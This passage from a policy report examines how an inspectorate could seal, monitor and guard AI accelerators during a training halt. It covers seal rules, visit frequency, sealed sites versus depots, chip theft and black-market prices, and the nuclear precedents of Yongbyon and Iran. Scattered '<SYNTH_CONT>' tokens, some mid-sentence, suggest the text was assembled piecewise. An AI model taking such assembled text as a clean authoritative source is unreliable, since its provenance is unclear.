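Remote monitoring therefore replaces some travel with office work, but unlike periodic visits, it requires a reviewer to be on duty at all hours. If nobody saw a 3 a.m. alarm until morning, the accelerators could already have been training for a few hours.

### Letting operators handle the seals

Operators can also do some of the inspectors' work. The IAEA's rules let them attach some seals and remove others, but if they do both to the same seal, an inspector must check it in between.

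If the owner's technicians attach a seal to a rack and an inspector examines it a week later, the seal's internal record shows whether the loop has been closed all week. If an inspector attaches the seal and the technicians remove it, the record shows when they removed it. But if the technicians both attach and remove the seal, no inspector ever sees it on the rack, and the record could show a loop closed all week even if the seal was never attached to the rack.

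At a data center, technicians could seal all 1,389 racks on the day of the shutdown, with cameras recording. Over the following days or weeks, inspectors would examine the seal loops and count the contents. A correctly closed seal does not show that accelerators were behind it when it was closed, so the cameras have to be running before sealing starts. Inspectors should also count a random sample within days, because they cannot tell a real tray from a dummy even on good footage.

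The same rule would work at a depot. The keeper could seal a room after a delivery, and an inspector would check the seal before the keeper could open the room again.

### How often to visit

The IAEA decides how intensively to inspect partly by estimating how long a government would need to complete each route to a bomb. It classes routes that would take two years or less as near-term, its shortest category, and checks shorter routes more often and more intensively. The entire halt on accelerators lasts two years, so everything that matters for them happens within the near-term category.

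If somebody removes *d* racks the day after a visit and has them running elsewhere immediately, the racks will reach 10²⁴ operations in about 162/*d* days. The next visit can therefore interrupt the run only if few racks were taken, and detecting such a small loss requires inspecting a large sample.

| Interval between visits | Largest loss that a visit would find in time | Racks to open for a 95% chance of finding it | Racks opened in a year |
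|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23 racks | 170 | 8,840 |
| 30 days | 5 racks | 627 | 7,524 |
| 90 days | 1 rack | 1,320 | 5,280 |

In every row, inspectors must open at least 5,000 racks a year at one site, yet they still could not stop the theft of a whole hall in time. A thief would need days to move and reinstall the racks, which gives inspectors a little more time, but newer chips reduce that time because they are faster than the H100. An owner who restarts a sealed site in place doesn't need to move the racks, so even daily visits would be too infrequent to protect against that.

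The warning therefore has to come from seals, meters and cameras that report within minutes, rather than from visits. Inspectors visit to confirm that those devices are working and that the racks still contain what the register lists. A monthly visit that opens 30 racks would be reasonable, as long as the remote record has no gaps. If a site's data link fails, inspectors should travel there at once rather than wait for the next scheduled visit.

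The timing of inspections also matters, because an owner who knows that inspectors come on the first of each month can plan around them. If inspectors instead have a one-in-30 chance of coming on any day, they still make about 12 visits a year, but an owner who needs a week for a breach has a 21 percent chance of a visit during that week. With an average of one random visit a week, the chance rises to 66 percent. The IAEA is also planning random inspections.

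Inspection routines can be slower at depots, because an owner would need days to get even one hall's worth of racks running again. The inspectorate must still receive the door alarm immediately so that the authorities can follow the trucks, but it has less need to keep an inspector nearby at all hours.

### Many sealed sites or a few depots

Suppose a halt covers ten sites like the example site, with 13,890 racks and a million accelerators in total. The inspectorate can seal them all in place or move them to two depots.

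To detect the loss of 139 racks, a tenth of one site's stock, inspectors have to open about 300 racks a month whether the racks are kept at ten sites or in two depots. Two depots would need far less sampling if the aim were to detect the loss of a tenth of the stock in each building, because that takes about 30 checks per building whether it holds 1,389 racks or 6,945. But a tenth of a depot's stock is about 694 racks, five times as many as a tenth of a site's. Concentrating the racks saves travel, seals and camera review, but it reduces sampling only if the inspectorate accepts a larger loss.

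The following estimate of monthly work assumes one visit a month to each location, with two inspectors each spending two days traveling. It also assumes that reading the seals on the halls and switchboards and checking the equipment takes two and a half days, and that reviewing images and alarms takes six. The sample of 300 is the only figure that is not an assumption.

| Inspector-days a month | Ten sealed sites | Two depots |
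|---|---|---|
| Opening 300 racks | 75 | 75 |
| Reading seals and checking equipment | 25 | 5 |
| Travel | 40 | 8 |
| Reviewing images and alarms | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

Quarantine rules could make inspectors' trips longer. In 2020, during the pandemic, IAEA staff spent 12,767 days in the field and another 2,362 in quarantine, nearly one for every five days of work. A host government that wanted to obstruct inspections could impose similar rules. Inspectors who live nearby avoid most of the delay, and the IAEA plans to strengthen its regional offices and use more remote data so that checks can continue through large disruptions.

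Depots take more inspection work to set up than sealing the racks in place. At four racks per inspector-day, counting and sealing 13,890 racks takes about 3,500 inspector-days. Cameras, meters and hall seals might add 500, bringing the total for sealing in place to about 4,000. Depots need nearly all of this work too, because the racks have to stay sealed until the trucks come. The move takes another 2,800 inspector-days if one inspector can check ten racks a day out of a data center and another can check ten a day into a depot. Equipping the two depots brings their total to about 7,000.

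The break-even length of a halt, beyond which depots need less inspection overall, is

T = (depot set-up − sealing set-up) ÷ (monthly sealing effort − monthly depot effort)

T = (7,000 − 4,000) ÷ (200 − 100) = 30 months

That is longer than the one to two years Buterin proposed, so sealing in place would need less inspection. The result could easily change, though, because it comes from dividing by a small monthly difference. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the set-up difference at 3,000.

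| Assumption | Sealed sites, inspector-days a month | Depots, inspector-days a month | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits everywhere | 200 | 100 | 30 months |
| Four visits a month to sealed sites, one to depots | 620 | 100 | 5.8 months |
| One sealed hall in ten needs a full recount each month | 547 | 100 | 6.7 months |
| Same racks spread over 100 sites of one hall each | 560 | 100 | 6.5 months |
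| Two inspectors on duty at all times at every location | 1,885 | 377 | 2 months |

Every change in the table brings the break-even down to well under a year. Accepting the loss of a tenth of each building also favors depots, but less strongly, with a break-even of about 19 months. Some changes would lengthen the break-even. If an inspector could check only five racks a day in or out, it would be almost five years.

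The row with 100 small sites supports the draft treaty's rule that clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents should move into fewer facilities. A team that flies to a site to open three racks spends most of its time travelling. These sites have 139 racks each, which makes them about ten times larger than that threshold, so the case for moving the smallest clusters should be stronger still.

Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock, as in the last row, takes three shifts a day, or about 183 inspector-days a month per location. This assumes that the inspectors open the racks and read the seals during their shifts, while other staff review the images. Ten sealed sites would need almost 22,000 inspector-days a year, one and a half times as many as the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2023. That would take about 100 people working 220 days a year, compared with 20 for the two depots.

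The amount of inspection needed therefore depends most on whether sealed sites require resident inspectors. Resident inspectors could confirm an alarm within minutes and help the inspectorate distinguish a restart from a faulty meter, but they could not prevent a restart. If cameras and meters have independent power and communication links, a regional team a few hours away might be enough for most sites. A government that distrusted its rival would probably still insist on having inspectors in the building.

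Even with inspectors on duty around the clock, savings on inspection would be a weak argument for depots. Using two depots instead of ten sites would save about 33,000 inspector-days over a two-year halt. That is €375 million at the IAEA's average cost per field day, but the real saving would be smaller because resident inspectors rarely travel. The slower restart would lose the owners of the ten sites up to $470 million, even if the accelerators were removed and returned at the fast rate. The stronger argument for depots is that there may be too few trained inspectors to staff every site, whatever the budget.

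### The first weeks

The shortage of inspectors would be worst at the start. To finish the 4,000 inspector-days of counting, sealing and equipping in 14 days, an inspectorate would need about 286 people working every day. That is more than seven times the number the IAEA had in the field on an average day in 2023.

Training inspectors after a halt begins would take too long. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course. In the year to June 2025, 11 people completed it and another 11 started, according to the IAEA. Chip inspectors wouldn't have to learn about radiation or nuclear chemistry, so a few weeks might be enough for those who only check seals and count trays. They would still need experienced colleagues who can recognize a well-made dummy or a rerouted power cable.

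An inspectorate with 40 people could cope by starting with the largest enclosures and working inward. If each inspector can fit 20 seals a day, 30 of them could seal the 600 hall openings at all ten sites on the first day, while the other ten started portable cameras. Over the next two days, the group could open 30 racks at each site, enough to reveal whether an owner had removed a tenth of the accelerators beforehand. Another 15 days would bring the sample to 268 racks per site. Counting the rest and installing the permanent cameras and meters would take until about day 100.

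With this order of work, the inspectorate could go about the first three weeks without detecting an owner who hid a dozen racks before the shutdown, and most of the first 100 days without detecting one who hid two or three. Attestation records from before the shutdown would reduce this risk, as would seals applied by operators.

Using depots would add to the inspection work but spread it over a longer period. If all ten sites had to be empty within 120 days, the 7,000 inspector-days would require 58 inspectors working every day, while 40 inspectors would take almost six months. Removing racks faster than inspectors can check them would be worse than leaving them in place, because neither a sealed hall nor a register protects a rack in an unrecorded crate on a truck.

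Governments could prepare by training a reserve of customs officers, nuclear inspectors and data center technicians, who would keep their ordinary jobs and practice a few days a year in active data centers. Technicians would be the most useful but also the most likely to have worked for an owner of the chips, so each team should include people from a rival company or country.

The reserve would also need money it could spend on the first day. At the IAEA's average cost, sealing the ten sites would come to about €45 million, not counting any monthly visits. Annual contributions from governments would be unreliable. In a statement on the IAEA's accounts for 2025, the EU expressed concern that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's regular budget assessment. A fund that governments pay into before a halt, or a fee on each registered accelerator, would keep late payments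 from delaying the first seals.

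## Theft by outsiders and employees

Unlike an owner who breaks the seals to use the accelerators, a thief only wants to sell them. A switched-off accelerator is as good a target for a thief as a running one, and the buyer may be in a country that is not taking part in the halt.

### What a stolen accelerator is worth

Dealers mostly quote prices for a stand-alone server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. In the spring of 2026, one cost about $550,000 in the United States, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. That is nearly $69,000 per accelerator. At that price, the 72 accelerators in a rack would be worth about $5 million, or $3,500 per kilogram of the rack's weight, including the steel cabinet.

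American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying B300s, so those that want them pay more. A B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million ($1 million) by the spring. Industry sources attribute the rise to strong demand and a crackdown on smugglers. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, citing the Financial Times, then gave a price of more than 8 million yuan. In November, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American level. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that a Shenzhen vendor also has customers in Russia and Iran.

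These are asking prices, and perhaps nobody pays the highest of them. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cites Shenzhen resellers who had run out of B300s and were steering customers to older models. Even servers built on the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. A custodian therefore can't assume that thieves will lose interest in chips as they age.

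At $3 million per eight-chip server, the 72 accelerators in a rack would be worth $27 million, or about $19,000 per kilogram. They would probably sell for less, because a tray pulled from a rack needs matching power, cooling and switches, while the eight-chip server works alone. Thieves also have to find a buyer who asks few questions. TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves* points out that buyers who spend millions usually want documents and proof of ownership. This gives some protection against resale to legitimate companies, but less against resale to buyers who cannot legally own the chips, because they can hardly insist on paperwork.

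### Smuggling and theft

Thieves probably supply very little of this market now. Most of the prosecutions in the news concern smugglers who buy chips from ordinary dealers and export them illegally. MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) quotes an American official who alleged falsified paperwork and fake contracts in a case that led to four arrests in November. In December, Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported that two businessmen were in custody over H100 and H200 chips.

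The cases grew in 2026. In March, prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to ship "billions of dollars" worth of equipment to China (The Washington Times, 2026). CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes another alleged scheme, routed through Thailand. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, covers the October arrest of a Californian dealer whom prosecutors accuse of sending servers through Malaysia and Singapore. In all five cases, the alleged crime is illegal export, not theft of the chips.

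The thefts are smaller, and the police have solved few of them. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that thieves took more than $7 million in Nvidia chips from a California warehouse in December 2024, within a day of their planned delivery. In July 2025, a truck carrying about $15 million in semiconductors and Apple products disappeared in Nevada. The authorities found the empty trailer in California two weeks later.

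The largest theft of only Nvidia hardware among these cases began on August 29, 2026. A truck identified as belonging to a food transport company collected six pallets worth $11.4 million from Oakland for delivery to Fort Worth, according to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026). The pickup went as planned, but investigators later lost track of the truck in southern California. The victim reported the theft to the Oakland police on September 13. The police had announced no arrests by early November, and Brink (2026) noted in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* that the carrier's identity was still unclear.

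Overhaul, a cargo security company, has counted more than $150 million in stolen AI equipment since it began keeping track, according to Rogelberg's *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (2026). That would buy about 4,800 H100s at their 2025 price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even if every stolen chip had gone to China, the thefts Overhaul counted would account for less than one percent of the median estimate. FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* also cautions that AI equipment is a small part of all cargo theft.

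A halt could change that proportion. Smugglers depend on dealers who have new chips to sell, and a halt that stopped production or registered every sale would cut off that supply. Anyone who still wanted accelerators would have to get them from the idle stock.

### How a halt would move the price

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in data centers abroad, a small test of what happens when governments close a legal source of computing. 方 reports that B300 rents in China had risen almost 10 percent by early December. In the United States, where supply was ample, the hourly rent fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. Stan describes how the rule also reportedly led owners to put thousands of B300s up for resale, presumably because they had lost customers. A halt would give far more owners a reason to sell, so the days between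 its announcement and the first seals would be dangerous.

Once the seals are on, the most that a buyer would pay for a stolen accelerator is roughly

price = R × 8,760 × T × u + V

where R is the hourly rent of a similar chip, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, T is how many years of the halt remain, u is the fraction of that time the buyer expects to use the chip before someone finds it, and V is what the buyer expects it to be worth afterward. (Electricity and other running costs would lower the result.)

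Suppose rents stay at $7.19 an hour, the halt has two years left, and the authorities are good at finding hidden computers, so the buyer expects to run the chip only a tenth of the time (u = 0.1). The computing is then worth about $13,000 to the buyer. If rents triple because legal computing is scarce, and the buyer expects to run the chip half the time, the computing is worth $189,000. The price could therefore rise or fall, and it depends heavily on how well governments police potential buyers. The worst case would be a country outside the agreement, where buyers could run the chips openly.

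The formula also implies that the price should fall as the end of the halt approaches, if people believe the end date. Better custody would raise the price. The crackdown on smuggling raised prices in China by making chips scarce, and a successful halt would likewise raise the price of every accelerator that had escaped it.

### From the hall to the depot

A burglar in a sealed hall would have to take individual trays, because whole racks are too heavy. The alarm would go off at once, but an idle site has few people to respond. The remaining employees might also steal, since they know the building well and some may be about to lose their jobs. At $3 million per eight-accelerator server in China, a tray of four accelerators would be worth $1.5 million there. If a dealer paid an employee a tenth of that, the employee would make $150,000 from one tray, more than most guards earn in a year. It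 would be sensible to require at least two people for every entry and to have someone with a different employer watch the cameras.

Employees probably have their best chance to steal accelerators during dismantling. Temporary crews come and go, the doors are open for much of the day, and hundreds of racks wait for trucks. The register changes hourly, so a missing tray could pass for a clerical error. If every rack keeps its seal while it waits, inspectors can trace a loss to a particular rack and shift.

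One truck with a dozen racks would carry 864 accelerators, worth $27 million at the H100's price and more than twice the Oakland loss. The insurance-data company Verisk runs CargoNet, which records cargo thefts in the United States and Canada. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) counts 3,594 incidents in 2025, with an average loss of $273,990. In the first nine months of 2026, incidents fell by a quarter, but losses rose 39 percent to $718.9 million, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). Nineteen thefts in the third quarter were worth $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier, and many involved electronics or data center materials.

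One reason valuable computers get stolen is that they often travel like any other freight. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) describes shipments worth several million dollars that move as ordinary dry goods, without security to match. Thieves also seem to choose trucks by what they think is inside. In September 2026, thieves took two trailers, one with Nvidia branding, from a self-driving truck company in California, but the cargo was 40,000 pounds of sand. Using unbranded trailers would be an easy precaution.

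In about 25% of third-quarter incidents, criminals obtained the goods by deception, for example by posing as the carrier. The FBI warned in April that hackers were impersonating legitimate businesses to redirect freight. TechSpot reports that investigators suspect drivers were involved in some unresolved thefts of AI equipment. The trend is unclear because the two main counts differ. CargoNet recorded a third fewer incidents in the third quarter than a year earlier, while Overhaul found that thefts at truck stops had nearly tripled (Guthrie, 2026).

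Warehouses and distribution centers were the most common targets in CargoNet's third-quarter data, ahead of truck stops. Because so much freight passes through them, this doesn't mean that each item they hold is at higher risk. A chip depot would be much quieter. Nothing should leave it for a year or more, so any truck at the loading dock would need explaining. But the racks would be easier to steal because they would already be in crates that a forklift could load. An Overhaul executive told Rogelberg that international crime rings have people among drivers and warehouse operators and know where the valuable goods are.

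### Standards for warehouses and trucks

The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry group that includes manufacturers and freight companies, publishes security standards for valuable goods. Its Facility Security Requirements grade warehouses from C to A and cover barriers, alarms, cameras, access control and staff vetting. Its Trucking Security Requirements also have three levels and cover locks, tracking and driver training. Independent auditors certify companies for three years at a time. A government that needed depots quickly could require the highest level of both standards, which would be much faster than writing its own rules.

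Some details of TAPA's warehouse standards would have to change for a chip depot. TAPA asks warehouses to keep camera recordings for at least 30 days, which is reasonable for goods that come and go within weeks. A chip depot should keep its recordings until the halt is over and the owners have their machines back, because monthly sampling might take five months to reveal a small loss. CargoNet's published quarterly totals do not separate certified warehouses from others, so they do not show how many thefts the standards prevent.

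### The gold at Toronto Pearson

On April 17, 2023, a flight from Zurich landed at Toronto Pearson airport with about 400 kilograms of gold, worth more than C$20 million, and C$2.5 million in foreign banknotes. Air Canada staff moved the shipment to the airline's guarded cargo warehouse. Less than three hours after the flight landed, a truck driver presented a waybill, the document that describes a shipment and entitles the holder to collect it. Staff loaded the gold and the driver left. When the security company Brink's came for the shipment that evening, it was gone.

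The waybill was a copy of one for a load of seafood legitimately collected the day before. Peel Regional Police said the copy came from a printer inside the cargo building. In April 2024 they announced charges against nine people, two of whom had worked for Air Canada at the time of the theft. By then the police had recovered about C$430,000 in cash but only about C$90,000 of the gold, in the form of six bracelets.

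Staff handed the gold over, so the guards and walls made little difference. A seal on the container would not have helped either, because the thieves did not need to open it before they drove away. The weak point was a release procedure that relied on a document the visitor brought. At a chip depot, the inspectorate should send each release permit directly to the keeper, who should check it against the register and confirm it with someone already known at the inspectorate. Two employees from different organizations should have to agree before a crate leaves. These safeguards would also help against the fraud suspected in many recent cargo thefts, and against the false warehouse records that have deceived lenders.

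Brink's sued, and Air Canada replied that an international convention limited its liability. Unless the sender declared a higher value, the limit was then about C$40 per kilogram, or roughly C$16,000 for the gold. Under similar terms, a carrier that lost a 1.4-tonne rack would owe only a small fraction of the rack's value, so a contract for moving accelerators should declare their full value.

### The explosives at Al Qaqaa

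Al Qaqaa was a large weapons complex south of Baghdad. The IAEA monitored high explosives there because some of them can set off a nuclear weapon. In January 2003 its inspectors verified about 342 tonnes at the complex and an associated store. About 195 tonnes of this was HMX, which the agency kept in sealed bunkers. The inspectors checked seals again in March, shortly before the American-led invasion forced them to leave Iraq.

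In October 2004 Iraq's interim government told the IAEA that the explosives were missing. It said looters had taken them after April 9, 2003, the day Baghdad fell, because nobody was guarding the site. The news broke a week before the American presidential election, and a dispute began immediately over when the explosives were taken.

The Pentagon suggested that Saddam Hussein's government might have moved the material before American troops arrived. It released a satellite photograph from March 17, 2003, that showed trucks outside a bunker at the complex, but outside analysts said the bunker was not one that held the HMX. An American officer said his unit had removed and destroyed about 250 tons of munitions in April, though he did not recall any IAEA seals. The best evidence against the Pentagon's suggestion was footage shot on April 18 by a Minnesota television crew traveling with American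 soldiers. It showed barrels of explosives in a bunker, and a former weapons inspector who watched it identified what appeared to be an IAEA seal.

The footage makes it likely that at least some of the HMX was still there after American troops first reached the area, which fits the Iraqi account. It does not show how much was left or whether other bunkers were already empty. The IAEA knew almost to the tonne what was missing because it had an accurate inventory, but it had no record of when the material left, because its seals did not transmit and no inspector could visit to read them. Inspectors had noted earlier that someone might get into the bunkers through the ventilation slats without touching the seals.

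With seals and cameras that report remotely, a chip inspectorate would at least know when it lost contact with a hall or depot, but it would still need guards to prevent looting. A halt might coincide with a war or a political collapse, so governments should decide beforehand who would protect the chips if the usual guards left.

### The average loss and the worst loss

The expected loss from theft is the chance of an incident multiplied by the share of the stock stolen. The table compares the example site's ten halls, treated as separate targets, with one depot holding the same 100,000 accelerators. All the chances are assumptions. The depot has the lower chance of an ordinary theft because the same security budget buys ten times as much protection for one depot as for each of ten halls. But its crates are ready to load, so the assumed loss from a successful theft there is two truckloads.

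| | Ten halls | One depot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an ordinary theft in a year | 5% for each hall | 2% |
| Share of the stock it takes | 0.2% (200 accelerators) | 1.7% (1,728) |
| Chance in a year that thieves take everything there | 1 in 10,000 for each hall | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of the stock it takes | 10% (10,000) | 100% (100,000) |
| Expected loss over two years | 0.22% (220) | 0.09% (89) |
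| Chance of at least one ordinary theft in two years | 64% | 4% |

On these numbers, the depot loses less than half as many accelerators on average as the halls do, and most likely loses none, but its worst case is ten times larger. Complete emptying adds 20 accelerators to both averages, because some hall on the list is ten times as likely to be emptied as the depot but holds a tenth of the stock. However, 10,000 accelerators would need 28 hours to perform the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and 100,000 would need about three.

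Emptying the depot would take 116 truckloads, which ordinary burglars could not manage. The guards would have to leave or join in, as may have happened on a smaller scale at Al Qaqaa. A custodian who mainly fears large training runs should give this possibility more weight than it has in the average. Even ordinary thefts differ in how soon they could support such a run. The 200 accelerators stolen from a hall would need about two months to reach the limit, while the 1,728 stolen from the depot would need a week if one buyer got them all.

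Spreading the chips across separate halls limits the largest possible theft only if a breach of one hall doesn't make the others easier to breach. If one company guards all ten halls, or one employee's pass opens them all, a corrupt insider could reach the whole stock without having to get past a depot's defenses.

The table also leaves out theft in transit. NVIDIA produced about 1,000 racks a week in 2025, which at $2.25 million each is $117 billion a year. The $150 million in losses that Overhaul has counted is about 0.13 percent of that, so one truckload in 1,000 is a reasonable guess at the theft rate for ordinary freight. Moving the racks to the depot and back takes 232 truckloads of 864 accelerators each, so the expected loss in transit is 200 accelerators. Adding the depot's expected loss of 89 brings the total to 289, which is more than the 220 expected from the sealed halls.

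The depot has the lower average loss only if thieves take fewer than about one truckload in 1,500. Guarded convoys might limit thefts to one truckload in 10,000, and the expected loss over the whole halt would then be about 109 accelerators. Police could escort all 232 trips because they are few and follow a known schedule, though escorting every delivery of AI hardware in the country would be impractical.

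## When the owner or the host government breaks the arrangement

The owner of a sealed data center already runs the building, and the host government can give the guards orders, so neither has to get past the guards as a thief would. The closest evidence on how governments break such arrangements comes from two nuclear cases. North Korea's plants at Yongbyon stood idle under seals for eight years, and Iran kept thousands of uranium enrichment centrifuges in monitored storage. Both governments later resumed the work they had stopped.

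Custody can prevent a breach from paying off only if someone can act before the machines are running again. That gives a simple test:

detection time + response time < restart time

Detection time runs from the start of the breach until the inspectorate learns of it. Response time runs from then until somebody has stopped the breach, for example by cutting the power, turning back the trucks or persuading the government to give way. Restart time runs from the start of the breach until the machines are working. Warning time is restart time minus detection time, and the test is whether the response time fits within it.

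The IAEA plans its checks around a similar deadline. It aims to detect the diversion of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

### Yongbyon, 1994 to 2003

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze a small reactor, a fuel rod plant and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. It also stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised two reactors less suited to making weapons, and 500,000 tons of heating oil a year until those reactors were ready. The IAEA kept inspectors in the country throughout, and says they worked in pairs, had 15 cameras running around the clock and could carry out a surprise inspection within an hour.

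In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment program, which North Korea denied. On November 14 the consortium supplying the oil announced it would suspend deliveries, as Kerr recounts in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. Four weeks later North Korea gave notice that it was ending the freeze.

The dates in the table come from Kerr and from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002).

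| Date | Event | Days since notice |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2002 | North Korea announces the restart and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | 0 |
| December 21 | North Koreans cut most of the seals at the reactor | 9 |
| December 22–24 | They cut seals at the spent fuel pond, the fuel rod plant and the reprocessing plant | 10–12 |
| December 27 | North Korea orders the inspectors out | 15 |
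| December 31 | The last two inspectors leave | 19 |
| January 6, 2003 | The IAEA's board condemns the restart | 25 |
| January 10 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | 29 |
| February 12 | The board refers the case to the UN Security Council | 62 |
| February 27 | American officials confirm that the reactor has restarted | 77 |

Detection was almost as fast as possible. The IAEA knew of North Korea's plan to cut the seals nine days before it happened, and its inspectors watched North Korean staff turn the cameras to the wall. The inspectors took the cut seals and the tapes home.

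The response was much too slow. The IAEA board voted 31 to 0 to refer North Korea to the Security Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, but Russia called the step premature, and South Korea and China wanted talks. Kerr's *North Korea Restarts Reactor; IAEA Sends Resolution to UN* reports that the Security Council had only passed the matter to a group of experts when the reactor restarted. At most 68 days passed between the first cut seal and the confirmed restart.

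Governments actually had longer than that. The reactor could make only about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The quicker route was to reprocess the 8,000 spent fuel rods in the pond, which an American official thought would yield enough for four to six weapons, and in late February North Korea had not begun moving them. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Better seals would have made no difference, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what to do when North Korea cut them. (Under a 2007 agreement, North Korea went further than sealing and disabled some of the equipment.)

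North Korea also argued that the freeze was part of its agreement with the United States, so the IAEA had no say in whether it ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea declared that its withdrawal took effect immediately. A government might likewise ignore the 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Centrifuges in storage at Natanz

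Iran's case is closer to storage in a depot. Under its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed more than 13,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total, and the IAEA monitored them continuously in storage, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016).

Iran removed its older centrifuges quickly. In the first four weeks, from October 18, 2015, it took 4,112 IR-1 machines out of Hall A at Natanz, about 147 a day, along with 160 of the more advanced IR-2m type, about six a day. These rates come from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015). The institute thought that Iran was deliberately dismantling the older machines first, so six a day is probably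 a poor guide to how fast it could have removed the IR-2m machines.

The removed machines went to Hall B of the same plant, where the pipework from Hall A was also stored. Iran's other enrichment plant, at Fordow, later sent its surplus there too, and *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* reports that the IAEA verified in January 2017 that the transfer was complete. Because the depot was inside the plant it was meant to disarm, anyone reinstalling the machines there would not have had to cross a border or public road.

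The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its limits step by step. In 2020 it started installing advanced centrifuges in the main plant again. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) traces the first cascade, of 174 IR-2ms, to a pilot plant at Natanz, where the machines had been in use rather than in storage. Inspectors found the cascade dismantled on September 27 and installed in its new place about two weeks later, on October 11. Connecting and starting it took almost five more weeks, and Iran began feeding it uranium on November 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Grows Uranium Stockpile*.

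In December 2020 Iran announced three more IR-2m cascades, and then another two. *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021) reports that by April 21, 2021, Iran had installed six, with up to 1,044 machines, along with two cascades of another advanced type. That is up to 870 extra IR-2ms in about 20 weeks, or six a day, the same rate at which Iran had removed them in 2015. Iran was pressuring other governments at the time, so it may have chosen the pace for political effect.

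The extra IR-2ms may well have come from Hall B, but the IAEA did not state their origin in its quarterly reports. Between September 2020 and February 2021, the only machines it recorded leaving storage were 117 IR-1s, which Iran used to replace broken ones. Everything still in storage remained under continuous monitoring, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The agency also found that Iran was making centrifuge rotors from carbon fiber that inspectors were not monitoring, and a government that can make new machines does not need to take them from storage.

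In late February 2021, Iran could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in as little as 3.1 months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). Other governments again knew that Iran was expanding its enrichment program, because Iran announced many of the steps and inspectors verified them. Years of sanctions and negotiation did not reverse the expansion. By June 2025, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, about as many as before the deal, and many were more advanced.

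### How inspectors lost track in Iran

Iran dismantled the monitoring more gradually than North Korea had. In February 2021 it stopped the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal. It left the IAEA's cameras running but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over later. It also stopped inspectors from servicing the equipment and replacing the storage media, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

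An episode from this period shows the advantage of a seal that inspectors can still check. Iran moved some machines for making centrifuge parts to Natanz. The IAEA's seals were still on them, so the agency could confirm that they were not running. According to the International Crisis Group, the agency could not tell whether production had begun at Isfahan, where it depended on recordings that Iran was withholding.

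In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the nuclear deal. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, and judged the loss permanent in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined the attack on June 22. The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. Inspectors returned in late August, and by mid-February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility except one in the early stages of construction, but Iran had not let them into any of the bombed ones.

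New American and Israeli attacks on February 28, 2026, halted the field checks again. The IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power plant between then and early June, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, said in September that it regretted the absence of inspections in the latest reporting period. Inspectors visited Bushehr again from September 12 to 15, and in November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

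The agency therefore cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent are. Its head, Rafael Grossi, has said that amount could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency's deadline for detecting a diversion is one month, but on November 19, 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium had been missing "for a year and a half", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

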